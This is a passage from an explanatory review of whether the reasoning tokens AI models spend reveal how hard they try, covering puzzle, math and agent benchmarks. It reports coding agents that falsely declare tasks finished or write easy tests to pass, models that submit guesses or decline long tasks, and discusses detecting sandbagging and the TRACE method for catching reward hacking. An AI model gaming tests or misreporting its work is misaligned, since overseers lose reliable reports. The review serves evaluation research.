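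Language models normally pick each token partly at random, but the Apple team also tested R1 with this randomness turned off. The model still failed, at eight disks instead of nine, so random token choice didn't cause the collapse. But a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness, and the test therefore doesn't rule out a steady accumulation of errors.

But accumulated errors can't explain the fall in token use. A model that kept writing moves would use about twice as many tokens on nine disks as on eight, whether or not the moves were right.

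### Models that decline to list the moves

People who read the models' output found a simpler reason for the fall. When Chan reproduced the Tower of Hanoi experiment, from nine disks onwards Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct general algorithm, then a wrong list of moves with no reasoning behind it. Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, regularly refused to attempt the list in its chat app.

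Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model worked out that the solution has 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and spent the rest of its effort looking for a shortcut. On smaller puzzles it remarked that the work would be tedious and then did it. Goedecke concludes that up to about eight disks the test measures whether the model can carry out a procedure, and beyond that whether it can find a shortcut.

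If that is right, the points on the effort curve aren't comparable, because the models used their tokens at seven disks to work through moves and at ten disks to decide what to do instead.

The Apple team's method may have hidden this behaviour. They analysed only responses in the requested format, which would exclude open refusals. A reply like the one Chan saw from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ended with a correctly formatted list of moves, would remain in the data as a wrong answer reached with few thinking tokens.

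Chan regards the behaviour as good judgment and suggests that it comes from training on mathematics and coding problems, where working through hundreds of steps of an algorithm by hand is rarely a good approach. The models' stated reason was not always accurate, though, since a list for nine disks takes about 5,000 tokens and would have fitted easily.

To test whether the models understood the puzzle, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out without a mistake.

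Shojaee and colleagues had already separated these two abilities. They put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics answered that the models already knew the algorithm. In the revised paper, the team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. This second test is weaker than it looks because the supplied procedure was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes them when they lead nowhere, so a model that followed it faithfully still had to find the solution.

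The two sides also disagreed about what the test should measure. Chan, who would rather write a program than list 1,023 moves by hand, argued for assessing the model together with its tools. The Apple team argued in their revised paper that letting models use tools would reveal nothing about their ability to reason through steps. In a capability evaluation, what to measure depends on the threat. If a model could cause harm by writing and running a program, its failure to list 1,023 moves by hand is not evidence that it is safe.

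### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because the list of moves is too long, they should do better when they only have to write a small part of it at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro with three to ten disks and ten trials at each size. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves, updated the puzzle, and asked for the next moves from the new position.

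The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. No single reply had to be long, so neither the token limit nor a reluctance to write hundreds of moves at once easily explains the failures. This is the strongest evidence from the puzzle experiments that a real limit contributed to the failures, although it comes from one model and a few trials.

Token use fell at eight disks and above here too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that the total is misleading, because a trial that goes wrong in the first few moves ends there and uses few tokens. They therefore looked at the average number of tokens per request, which also dropped, and concluded that the model implicitly recognised the task as infeasible. But when trials end early, the average covers only requests from the beginning of the puzzle. If opening moves take less thought than later ones, the average will fall even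 if the model hasn't reduced its effort.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns, each proposing the next few moves. Accuracy was worse, and the pair began to have trouble at four disks, but token use stayed high even on the puzzles they couldn't solve. In most trials, they made legal moves back and forth without getting any closer to the goal. The researchers suggest that the two copies treated the puzzle as solvable. The format alone may explain why they kept going, since each copy had to propose more moves every turn and had no obvious way to stop.

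The same model on the same puzzle reduced its effort under one procedure but not the other, so the shape of the curve depended on how the researchers asked the question. The extra tokens also did not improve the results, so a rising curve does not prove that the model is using its full ability.

### Quitting because success is unlikely

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 stopped short on the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Whether this was early quitting depends on what would have happened if they had continued. At the error rate in the table, a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves for ten disks would get them all right about once in 900 attempts. More work would barely raise its chance of success, so under the stopping rules described earlier, it should quit. In that case, the drop in effort is a decision to stop, but the failure is still close to an incapacity, at least for writing the list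 by hand in one go.

Motivational intensity theory predicts the same shape, with effort falling once a task looks impossible. Testing whether the models were right to stop would require making them continue and scoring the result. Goedecke expected that training or prompting a model to persist could get it through the thousand moves, but did not try it.

The puzzles with short answers are better evidence of a limit, because no model could reasonably have refused them as too long to write out. Goedecke acknowledges in a note added after publication that the models failed earlier on the other puzzles, where they had far fewer moves to write. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and the checkers puzzle with four checkers of each colour takes 24. A completed 12-by-12 Tents grid has only 144 cells, yet o3-mini's effort declined on grids above 100 cells.

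Even so, the River Crossing failures were partly due to the puzzle's wording. Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle under its more common names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals", than when it involved actors and agents. They sometimes gave the correct answer even though their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they remembered a published solution. The better scores therefore don't show that the models could solve the puzzle by reasoning, but an evaluator who relied on Apple's wording would have underestimated how often they could produce a correct answer.

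## Does the same drop appear in newer models and on research-level problems?

Some 2026 models spend fewer tokens on the hardest research math problems, as several 2025 models did on oversized puzzles. But Kimi K2.6 shows no such drop on the same problems, and in several other datasets models use more tokens on the items they get wrong. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers averaged different sets of runs.

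### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The falling token counts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described earlier come from HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, sort the problems into four solvability levels:

- Level 0 contains ten problems that people have already solved.
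- Level 1 problems are unsolved, but known techniques or near-term AI would probably be enough.
- Level 2 problems need significant new insights.
- Level 3 problems are ones whose solution would be a major breakthrough.

The team assigned the levels by its own judgment and offers them as a rough guide, because nobody knows exactly how hard an unsolved problem is. GPT-5.6 Sol Max has since solved three problems at level 1 and three at level 2.

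With few exceptions, each model attempted each problem once at its highest effort setting. The table gives the average tokens on failed runs, in thousands.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
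| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, average token use in failed runs falls by 27% to 36% from level 0 to level 3. More than half of each fall happens between levels 0 and 1, and each model's level 0 average comes from only seven failed runs. From level 1 to level 3, the falls are between 10% and 18%. For GPT 5.4 Pro, the team gives only the average over all runs. It rises from 34,900 tokens at level 0 to 51,200 at level 1 and then falls to 26,900 at level 3, which is the closest match to the puzzle curves.

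The team also counted how often the three models with readable traces (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) switched strategy, by searching for keywords that mark a change of approach. From level 0 to level 3, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.16 to 1.81 switches per 1,000 tokens, GLM's from 1.04 to 3.00, and Kimi's from 1.45 to 3.41. Kimi switched about every 290 tokens at level 3, compared with about every 690 at level 0. Its total token count hardly changed, so an effort curve would not show this change.

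The team suggests that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner, based on the combination of falling totals and faster switching. Only DeepSeek clearly shows both, because Claude's and Gemini's traces are hidden. Faster switching could be underthinking, in which a model drops promising lines too soon, or the model may have found no promising lines to follow.

In one trace, DeepSeek was looking for a formula for the volume of a mathematical knot. It tried several combinations of known functions, found that none matched the target value, and wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something." It then submitted a formula that it described as a guess. DeepSeek's traces also contain possible signs of time pressure, although neither the instructions nor the problem mentioned a time limit. A model that behaves as if it had a deadline may well stop too soon, but nobody tested whether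 DeepSeek would have found the formula if made to continue.

### Surrender after a long attempt

An older DeepSeek model, V3.2, usually gave up late. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 900 grid puzzles of six kinds at three difficulty levels. GPT-5 mini then marked an "explicit surrender" in the traces wherever V3.2 gave up, asked for a solver program or said it couldn't proceed.

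| Outcome | Runs | Mean tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 308 | 21,801 | 12,174 |
| Failed with explicit surrender | 464 | 42,425 | 8,713 |
| Failed in another way | 128 | 34,632 | 15,423 |

No surrender came before 22,305 tokens, and runs that ended in surrender used on average 1.23 times as many tokens as the other failures. This looks more like giving up after a long attempt than quitting early. The researchers concluded that the model gave up because its reasoning had already broken down. They caution, however, that harder puzzles produce both more surrenders and longer traces. Most groups of puzzles of the same kind and difficulty contained too few other failures for a fair comparison.

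DeepSeek didn't run out of tokens, since the researchers allowed up to 100,000 per puzzle, and at least some of the puzzles were within its ability. In Galaxies, the player divides a grid into regions that look the same when rotated by half a turn. When the grid was drawn in text characters, DeepSeek solved 1.3% of these puzzles and gave up on every medium-difficulty one. When the researchers wrote the same grids as rows of numbers, it solved 29.3%. Giving up after a long attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because better elicitation may still fix the failure.

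### An average that keeps rising

On the GIM benchmark, average tokens rise steadily with difficulty, with no drop. Patel and colleagues describe the rise as roughly exponential, meaning that each step up in difficulty multiplies the average by about the same factor. The benchmark is hard enough to reveal a drop, since its strongest model has an estimated ability of about 1.6 and 5% of the items have a difficulty above 10.3 on the same scale.

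But the curve averages over all the model configurations in the study, and an average can hide drops in individual models. In the invented example below, each model doubles its effort with every step up in difficulty until it reaches its limit, then reduces it. Effort is measured in thousands of tokens.

| Difficulty | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
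| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 64 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 128 | 48 |

The average rises at every step, even though two of the three models have given up by the end. Models that use many tokens dominate an average like this, and they may be the ones that keep going longest.

Patel and colleagues say that essentially every model writes longer traces on harder items. If so, large drops can't be common on GIM. But a model's token count could still rise over most of the difficulty range and fall on the hardest few items, and only separate curves for each model would show whether that happens.

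Models differ in how they respond to difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The weaker models reasoned for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones, while the stronger models did more of their reasoning on the hard tasks. A flat effort curve can therefore come from a model that doesn't adjust to difficulty, whether or not it is withholding effort.

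Test conditions also matter. In the shared-budget exams of *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, the correlation between difficulty and tokens was +0.33 with five questions, three times as strong as with twenty. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens it received. This doesn't fit well with theories in which a model's effort depends on the value of success, at least if points measure that value.

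### Why failed runs are hard to compare

The average number of tokens spent on failed runs can fall as problems get harder, even when a model is equally persistent at every difficulty level. Suppose a model will spend up to 100,000 tokens on three of ten easy problems, because they offer many things to try, and up to 40,000 on the other seven. It solves those seven and fails the three long ones, so its failed runs average 100,000 tokens. On ten hard problems with the same mix, it fails all ten, so the average falls 42% to 58,000.

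This issue affects the HorizonMath results. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three level 0 problems with about 25,000 tokens each, and leaving out those short successes accounts for about two-thirds of its fall in the table.

Adding the successful attempts back in doesn't solve the problem, because a model stops when it finds an answer. A success after 25,000 tokens shows only that the model would have used at least that many before giving up. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, and their statistical methods for survival times could help estimate how long a model would keep working without an answer.

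Stronger models leave fewer failures to study. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved seven of the ten level 0 problems, so its average for failed runs there would be based on only three. A strong model solves most of the items on ordinary benchmarks, and few are far enough beyond its limit to reveal a drop. In the study that compared people with reasoning models, Wang had to exclude arithmetic because the models made almost no mistakes. On a test of relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight mistakes. HorizonMath, by contrast, has so few solvable problems that it can't show much of the rising part of the curve.

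Several researchers have instead compared how many tokens models use on wrong and right answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used this comparison to check whether models abandon hard problems early. Across 25 models, wrong answers took 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones on average, and GPT-5's took 1.86 times as many. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic into a form that a computer can check, and its median failure used four to six times as many tokens as its median success. The paper concludes that a shortage of computation did not hold the model back.

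These results are compatible with a drop on the hardest items, because a model can use more tokens when it fails than when it succeeds and still stop sooner on a hopeless problem than on a difficult one. Opus 4.6 shows both patterns on HorizonMath. Its wrong answers average 82,400 tokens and its right ones 43,800, but its failed runs get shorter as the problems get harder.

Wrong answers also come mostly from harder items, so comparing them with right answers mixes persistence with difficulty. On Wang's relational reasoning test, every model's wrong answers had longer traces overall, but when Wang compared different models' attempts at the same item, the right answers had longer traces. This result is fragile, because there were few errors and the direction reversed again when the analysis included data from people.

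The same confusion affects predictions of failure in coding agents. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested a system that monitored the start of each run and restarted those that seemed likely to fail. With this system, agents solved at most two percentage points more tasks than with random restarts. The gain came from choosing which tasks to restart, not from telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

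### Agents that stop before the job is done

Agents that work through long tasks often stop with most of their budget unused. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models business workflows of increasing size. It measured size by the number of tokens a simple rule-based program exchanged with its tools while completing the workflow, so the scale didn't depend on the tested models. The program completed every workflow, so all of them were possible, and agents could make more tool calls than the program had needed.

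In some failed runs, the agent submitted a final answer after meeting less than a quarter of the goals, with more than half of its tool calls unused. These runs made up 2.4% of failed runs with a submitted answer on the smallest workflows and 54.0% on the largest.

In six of the seven business settings, agents completed more goals as the workflows grew, but the number of required goals grew faster. A graph of completed goals would therefore rise with difficulty, while a graph of the share completed would fall. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed only 1.9% of the largest workflows, compared with 52.4% for Grok 4.6. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol solved open problems on HorizonMath, so a general lack of reasoning ability seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

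Coding agents often stop because they believe they have finished. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, with two to four hours for each. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the code only against their own expectations. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess which tests the evaluator will run, write a few easy ones and stop as soon as those pass. According to Fu, Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "agentic laziness".

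These agents stop early because they conclude the task is complete, unlike DeepSeek-R1, which stopped listing puzzle moves because it concluded the task was impossible. Both produce a short failed run, so an evaluator has to read the agent's final message to tell them apart. The message sometimes shows a different reason for stopping. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), some short runs were requests for clarification or open refusals. A research agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) stopped after about 65 seconds with only a hypothesis written and said it was ready for the next instruction, apparently expecting a reply.

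Models also vary in how early they stop when they fail. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit of 150 actions, while a model called Inkling used all 150 in more than half of its runs. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, a Gemini model had typically used 19% of its budget when it wrongly declared itself done.

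Yet coding agents can also persist when a task is impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks containing obstacles they could not remove without outside help. In nearly every run, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognise that it was stuck, but 34.0% of runs still used up the whole budget. Giving the agents a tool for asking for help cut this to 6.7%. The long runs had less to do with ability or determination than with the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

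Training can also move the stopping point. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared versions of a command-line agent trained on example runs of different lengths. The version trained on the shortest examples, up to about 4,000 tokens, tended to stop too soon. The version trained on examples of up to 16,000 tokens tended to continue too long and sometimes broke a program that already worked. On one task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, averaging 23 rounds, while a version trained on examples half as long succeeded in five of eight, averaging 13 rounds.

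## Is the number of reasoning tokens a fair measure of effort?

The number of reasoning tokens is a fair measure of how much a model writes, but not of how much the writing helps. A longer trace takes more computation, but models can write a thousand tokens on a trivial sum, and they often write the most on problems they get wrong. Two models with the same effort curve may therefore have done very different amounts of useful work.

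### Overthinking on easy problems

A model that overthinks keeps writing when more reasoning no longer improves its answer. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reasoning models used about 1,000 tokens on "1 + 1 = ?".

Overthinking can even make an easy task look harder than a difficult one. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. The second task is unlikely to be easier, since it also includes a squaring step, and R1's accuracy on it was 12.5% lower. If these two tasks were graphed, effort and accuracy would both fall as difficulty rose, as they did on the oversized puzzles. But part of the fall in effort could come from unnecessary reasoning tokens on the easy task.

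According to Quanta Magazine, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in open reasoning models had very little effect on the answers to benchmark math questions. Removing half of the steps hardly hurt performance. A token count gives steps that had little effect as much weight as the steps that produced the answer.

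Too little reasoning also lowers accuracy, so there should be a best length in between. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for it on tasks that a finite automaton can solve. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Models reasoned for longer when the machine needed more steps, but not when it had more states. Token counts may therefore rise with one kind of difficulty but not another. If an evaluator ranked the difficulty of these tasks by the number of states, a model's effort curve could be flat even if the model was doing its best.

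### Underthinking on hard problems

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the term "underthinking" for dropping promising lines of reasoning too soon. They studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Another language model split each reasoning trace into "thoughts" wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach.

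On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the models' wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than their right ones and 418% more changes of approach, so individual lines of reasoning were shorter on average in the wrong answers.

A model may switch often because it drops good ideas or because it never has any. To separate these cases, the team asked two other models whether each thought could have led to the right answer. They then calculated an underthinking score over the N wrong answers:

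ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

Tᵢ is the total number of tokens in the i-th wrong answer, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the end of its first sound thought. In one example, QwQ wrote 25 thoughts totaling 7,681 tokens, and the first thought was already sound and ended after 411 tokens. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95, because 95% of the tokens came after an idea that would have been enough. An answer with no sound thought scores zero, since the team attributes such failures to a lack of understanding.

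The table gives accuracy and underthinking scores, both as percentages.

| Test | QwQ accuracy | QwQ underthinking | R1 accuracy | R1 underthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | 84.3 | 58.2 | 92.5 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.6 | 48.3 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 37.0 |

R1 was more accurate on all three tests, but its underthinking score was lower only on AIME. A more accurate model can therefore waste a larger share of its tokens when it answers incorrectly.

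These scores depend heavily on the judges. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one sound thought. But when they checked the judges on 55 unsound thoughts, the judges wrongly approved about 18%. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten unsound thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved. The judges also saw the correct answer, which may have made a weak beginning look more promising than it was. Some of what looks like underthinking could therefore be a lack of ability.

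Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting thoughts shorter than 100 tokens, and found more of them on harder problems. This increase, like the faster switching on HorizonMath's hardest problems, could reflect underthinking or incapacity.

The more convincing evidence comes from an intervention. Whenever a model changed approach, a separate scoring model rated the line of thought the first model had just abandoned. If the rating was high, the system returned to that point and inserted a prompt to explore the idea thoroughly. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, while its average response fell from 16,924 tokens to 15,940. All five models tested became more accurate on that exam, and four of them wrote less. The scoring model's judgment may explain part of the gain, but the result shows that a model can do more useful work with fewer tokens.

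### Do tokens track human thinking time?

On many tests, token counts rise with difficulty. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared reasoning models with people in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave both groups seven kinds of problem, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. A set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the rule to a new grid, took the most of both.

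Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, correlate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens with human response times. Among problems of the same kind, the average correlation was 0.57, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Across the seven kinds of problem it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven averages.

PNAS, which published the study, printed several critical letters in 2026. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that if the tokens reflected the work a problem requires, changing their number should change the results. They varied the length of the reasoning traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also used about as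 many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data, and that models may simply reproduce this pattern. A model could then write more about a hard problem without needing the extra computation.

Hu and Wang later tested the arithmetic claim on gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They compared simpler and more complex sums in several ways, such as adding two numbers or three, and the models used more tokens on the more complex sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. But they counted only the direction of each difference, so a tiny increase counted as much as a large one.

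The letter's main experiment shows that gpt-oss-120b could do without most of its reasoning on five fairly easy tasks. Arithmetic, for instance, leaves almost no room for improvement. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless on harder tasks.

Reasoning clearly helped on harder questions in an August 2026 study. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped the model Qwen3-14B after a set number of tokens and made it answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, accuracy rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% after 512 tokens and 76.6% after 8,192. The content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an equally long piece about a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points.

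Hu and Wang also summarise two other letters. Dujmović argued that two systems can show the same pattern of processing demands without sharing a mechanism. Y. Hu argued that reasoning tokens may act as scaffolding that helps the model produce its next tokens but does not record the computation behind the answer.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is real and needs an explanation, whether or not people and models use the same algorithm. De Varda doesn't treat the reasoning text as a transcript of the model's thinking either. The text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and de Varda told MIT News that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form.

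An evaluator can use an effort curve without deciding whether models reason like humans. The curve needs token counts that change with difficulty, and on most of these tasks they do. To treat a short trace as a cause of failure, the evaluator also needs evidence that more reasoning would raise accuracy, and whether it would varies from task to task.

### Why ordinary failures run long

A correlation across problems doesn't show whether a model spends its tokens on attempts that succeed. Wang therefore distinguishes "difficulty registration" from "deliberation allocation". A solver registers difficulty if it spends longer on harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how it distributes further work once it meets difficulty, including whether it persists or gives up. Ranking problems by time spent can give the same order for two solvers, even if one quickly abandons many hard attempts and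 the other works on them at length and still fails.

Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues released, covering people, six reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. The main test was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles. People spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models' traces were shorter when they succeeded. The reasoning models also wrote longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

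When people attempt the same puzzle, the successful attempts tend to be longer. Comparing all right and wrong attempts together would have hidden this, because people solve easy puzzles quickly, which makes successes look short. In the human data the two effects nearly cancel out, so right and wrong attempts appear to last about equally long.

To remove this problem, Wang fitted a regression with item fixed effects, meaning that every puzzle has its own baseline:

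log t = α + βc + β_LRM(c × LRM) + δ_agent + γ_item + ε

Here t is the length of the attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and LRM (large reasoning model) is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. γ_item accounts for how long a puzzle usually takes, and δ_agent accounts for how much each model usually writes. After these adjustments, β is the difference between successful and failed human attempts at the same puzzle, and β_LRM is how much that difference changes for models.

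On H-ARC, β_LRM was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). If people's successes and failures lasted equally long, a model's successful traces would be about half the length of its failed ones. On INTUIT, a test of intuitive physical and social reasoning, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (β_LRM = −0.41).

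On Cortes, the relational reasoning test with the fragile result described earlier, β_LRM was −0.97. When the models were analysed alone, their successful traces were about 36% longer than their failed ones on the same item. When Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 items they shared, the models' successful traces were about 39% shorter than their failed ones. In this joint analysis, the much larger human sample largely determined each item's baseline.

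All three datasets contain only one outcome per model and item, so they compare different models attempting the same problem. The fixed effects control for a puzzle's general difficulty and a model's usual wordiness, but not for a puzzle being unusually hard for one model. That model might write more and fail more often on it, even if its successful and failed attempts would be equally long on average over many tries. Only repeated runs of the same model on the same item, as in Wang's proposed budget experiment, could show whether this is happening.

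For people, Wang could also measure work by counting the changes they made to the grid. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter made 79. Accounting for these changes roughly halved the link between time and success, so part of the extra time on successful attempts went into visible work on the puzzle. For models, Wang could only examine the text. Failed Cortes traces repeated more five-word sequences than successful ones of similar length, which suggests that some of their extra length added little.

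Failed attempts are also longer in other settings. In *How AI agents search*, agents that look up information usually produced longer traces when their answers were wrong, although the effects were small and some agents didn't show them. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on surgery questions it got wrong and 2.0 on those it got right. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, took the same time on both. Neither comparison separates the effect of persistence from that of question difficulty.

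These experiments gave the models no reason to underperform. Long failed traces are therefore common in models that aren't sandbagging, and an evaluator shouldn't treat one as a sign of it. A very short failed trace on a moderately difficult problem is more unusual and worth reading. On the hardest problems, a very short failed trace is weaker evidence of sandbagging, because several models on HorizonMath wrote less there with no known reason to underperform.

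### What an effort setting changes

An evaluator can also test how the effort setting affects the curve. Hu and Wang ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's tasks. The setting hardly changed trace length on arithmetic. It had more effect on tasks with longer traces, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks. The correlation between average token counts and human response times across the tasks stayed at about 0.89 at all three settings.

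Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on length and that training determines how a model distributes its tokens among problems. If so, an evaluator learns very little from changing the setting on easy items, because the model never comes close to the limit.

But their experiment can't show this for reasoning models in general. They point out that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the traces, as happened on arithmetic. Their statistical tests of whether the setting affected the correlations within each task were inconclusive.

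Other models respond far more strongly to the effort setting. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, which tested how the way options are presented affects an agent's choices, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium.

Even the gpt-oss models responded more to the effort setting on harder questions. Carlon and colleagues tested them on 198 graduate science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, pairing runs on the same question at different settings. In 13.5% to 73.7% of pairs, depending on the model, test and setting, the low- or medium-effort run finished within 512 tokens while the high-effort run kept going. A classifier could also identify the setting with 70% accuracy from the first 64 tokens. So the setting affects how a model begins its reasoning, which a simple limit on length would not explain.

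Carlon and colleagues also tested whether lower effort leads to better reasoning per token. They let a model finish reasoning at low or medium effort, cut its high-effort reasoning on the same question to the same length, and had it answer from each. Answers from the finished lower-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate.

At a fixed cut of 512 tokens, most of lower effort's advantage came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had already finished and the high-effort run had not. When both runs were unfinished, the researchers found no clear difference, and high effort could be more accurate when allowed to finish. The advantage therefore doesn't mean that lower effort produces better reasoning. The first 512 tokens may contain a complete argument at one setting and only the beginning of one at another, so an evaluator shouldn't combine settings in one effort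 curve.

Prompts also change token counts, though not always as intended. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use, it wrote slightly less than usual, but the size of the limit made almost no difference. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Asking the model to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early had a much larger effect, cutting the median on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%.

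Small changes to the task can also affect how much a model costs to run. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the task offered a default option as when it didn't.

Token counts are also hard to compare between models. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can count as more tokens for one model than for another. In addition, a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model.

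### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

Token counts measure displayed effort, or how much reasoning the model wrote. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) estimate how much of that reasoning the answer needed. They developed their method, TRACE, to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. A model that has found the right answer hidden in the question needs almost no reasoning, but it can still write a long, plausible solution.

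TRACE works as follows:

1. Take a completed reasoning trace.
2. Cut it off at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once. For math, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut.
4. Calculate the average reward at each cut. On a math problem with one correct answer, this is the share of sampled answers that are right.
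5. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score.
6. Compare the score with the model's average before the training under investigation. A higher score suggests hacking.

The following invented example shows the average reward for two models that both end with the right answer.

| Share of reasoning kept | Model that solves the problem | Model that copies a hidden answer |
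|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The two models' traces might be equally long, even though the model that solves the problem needs nearly all of its reasoning and the other could have answered almost immediately.

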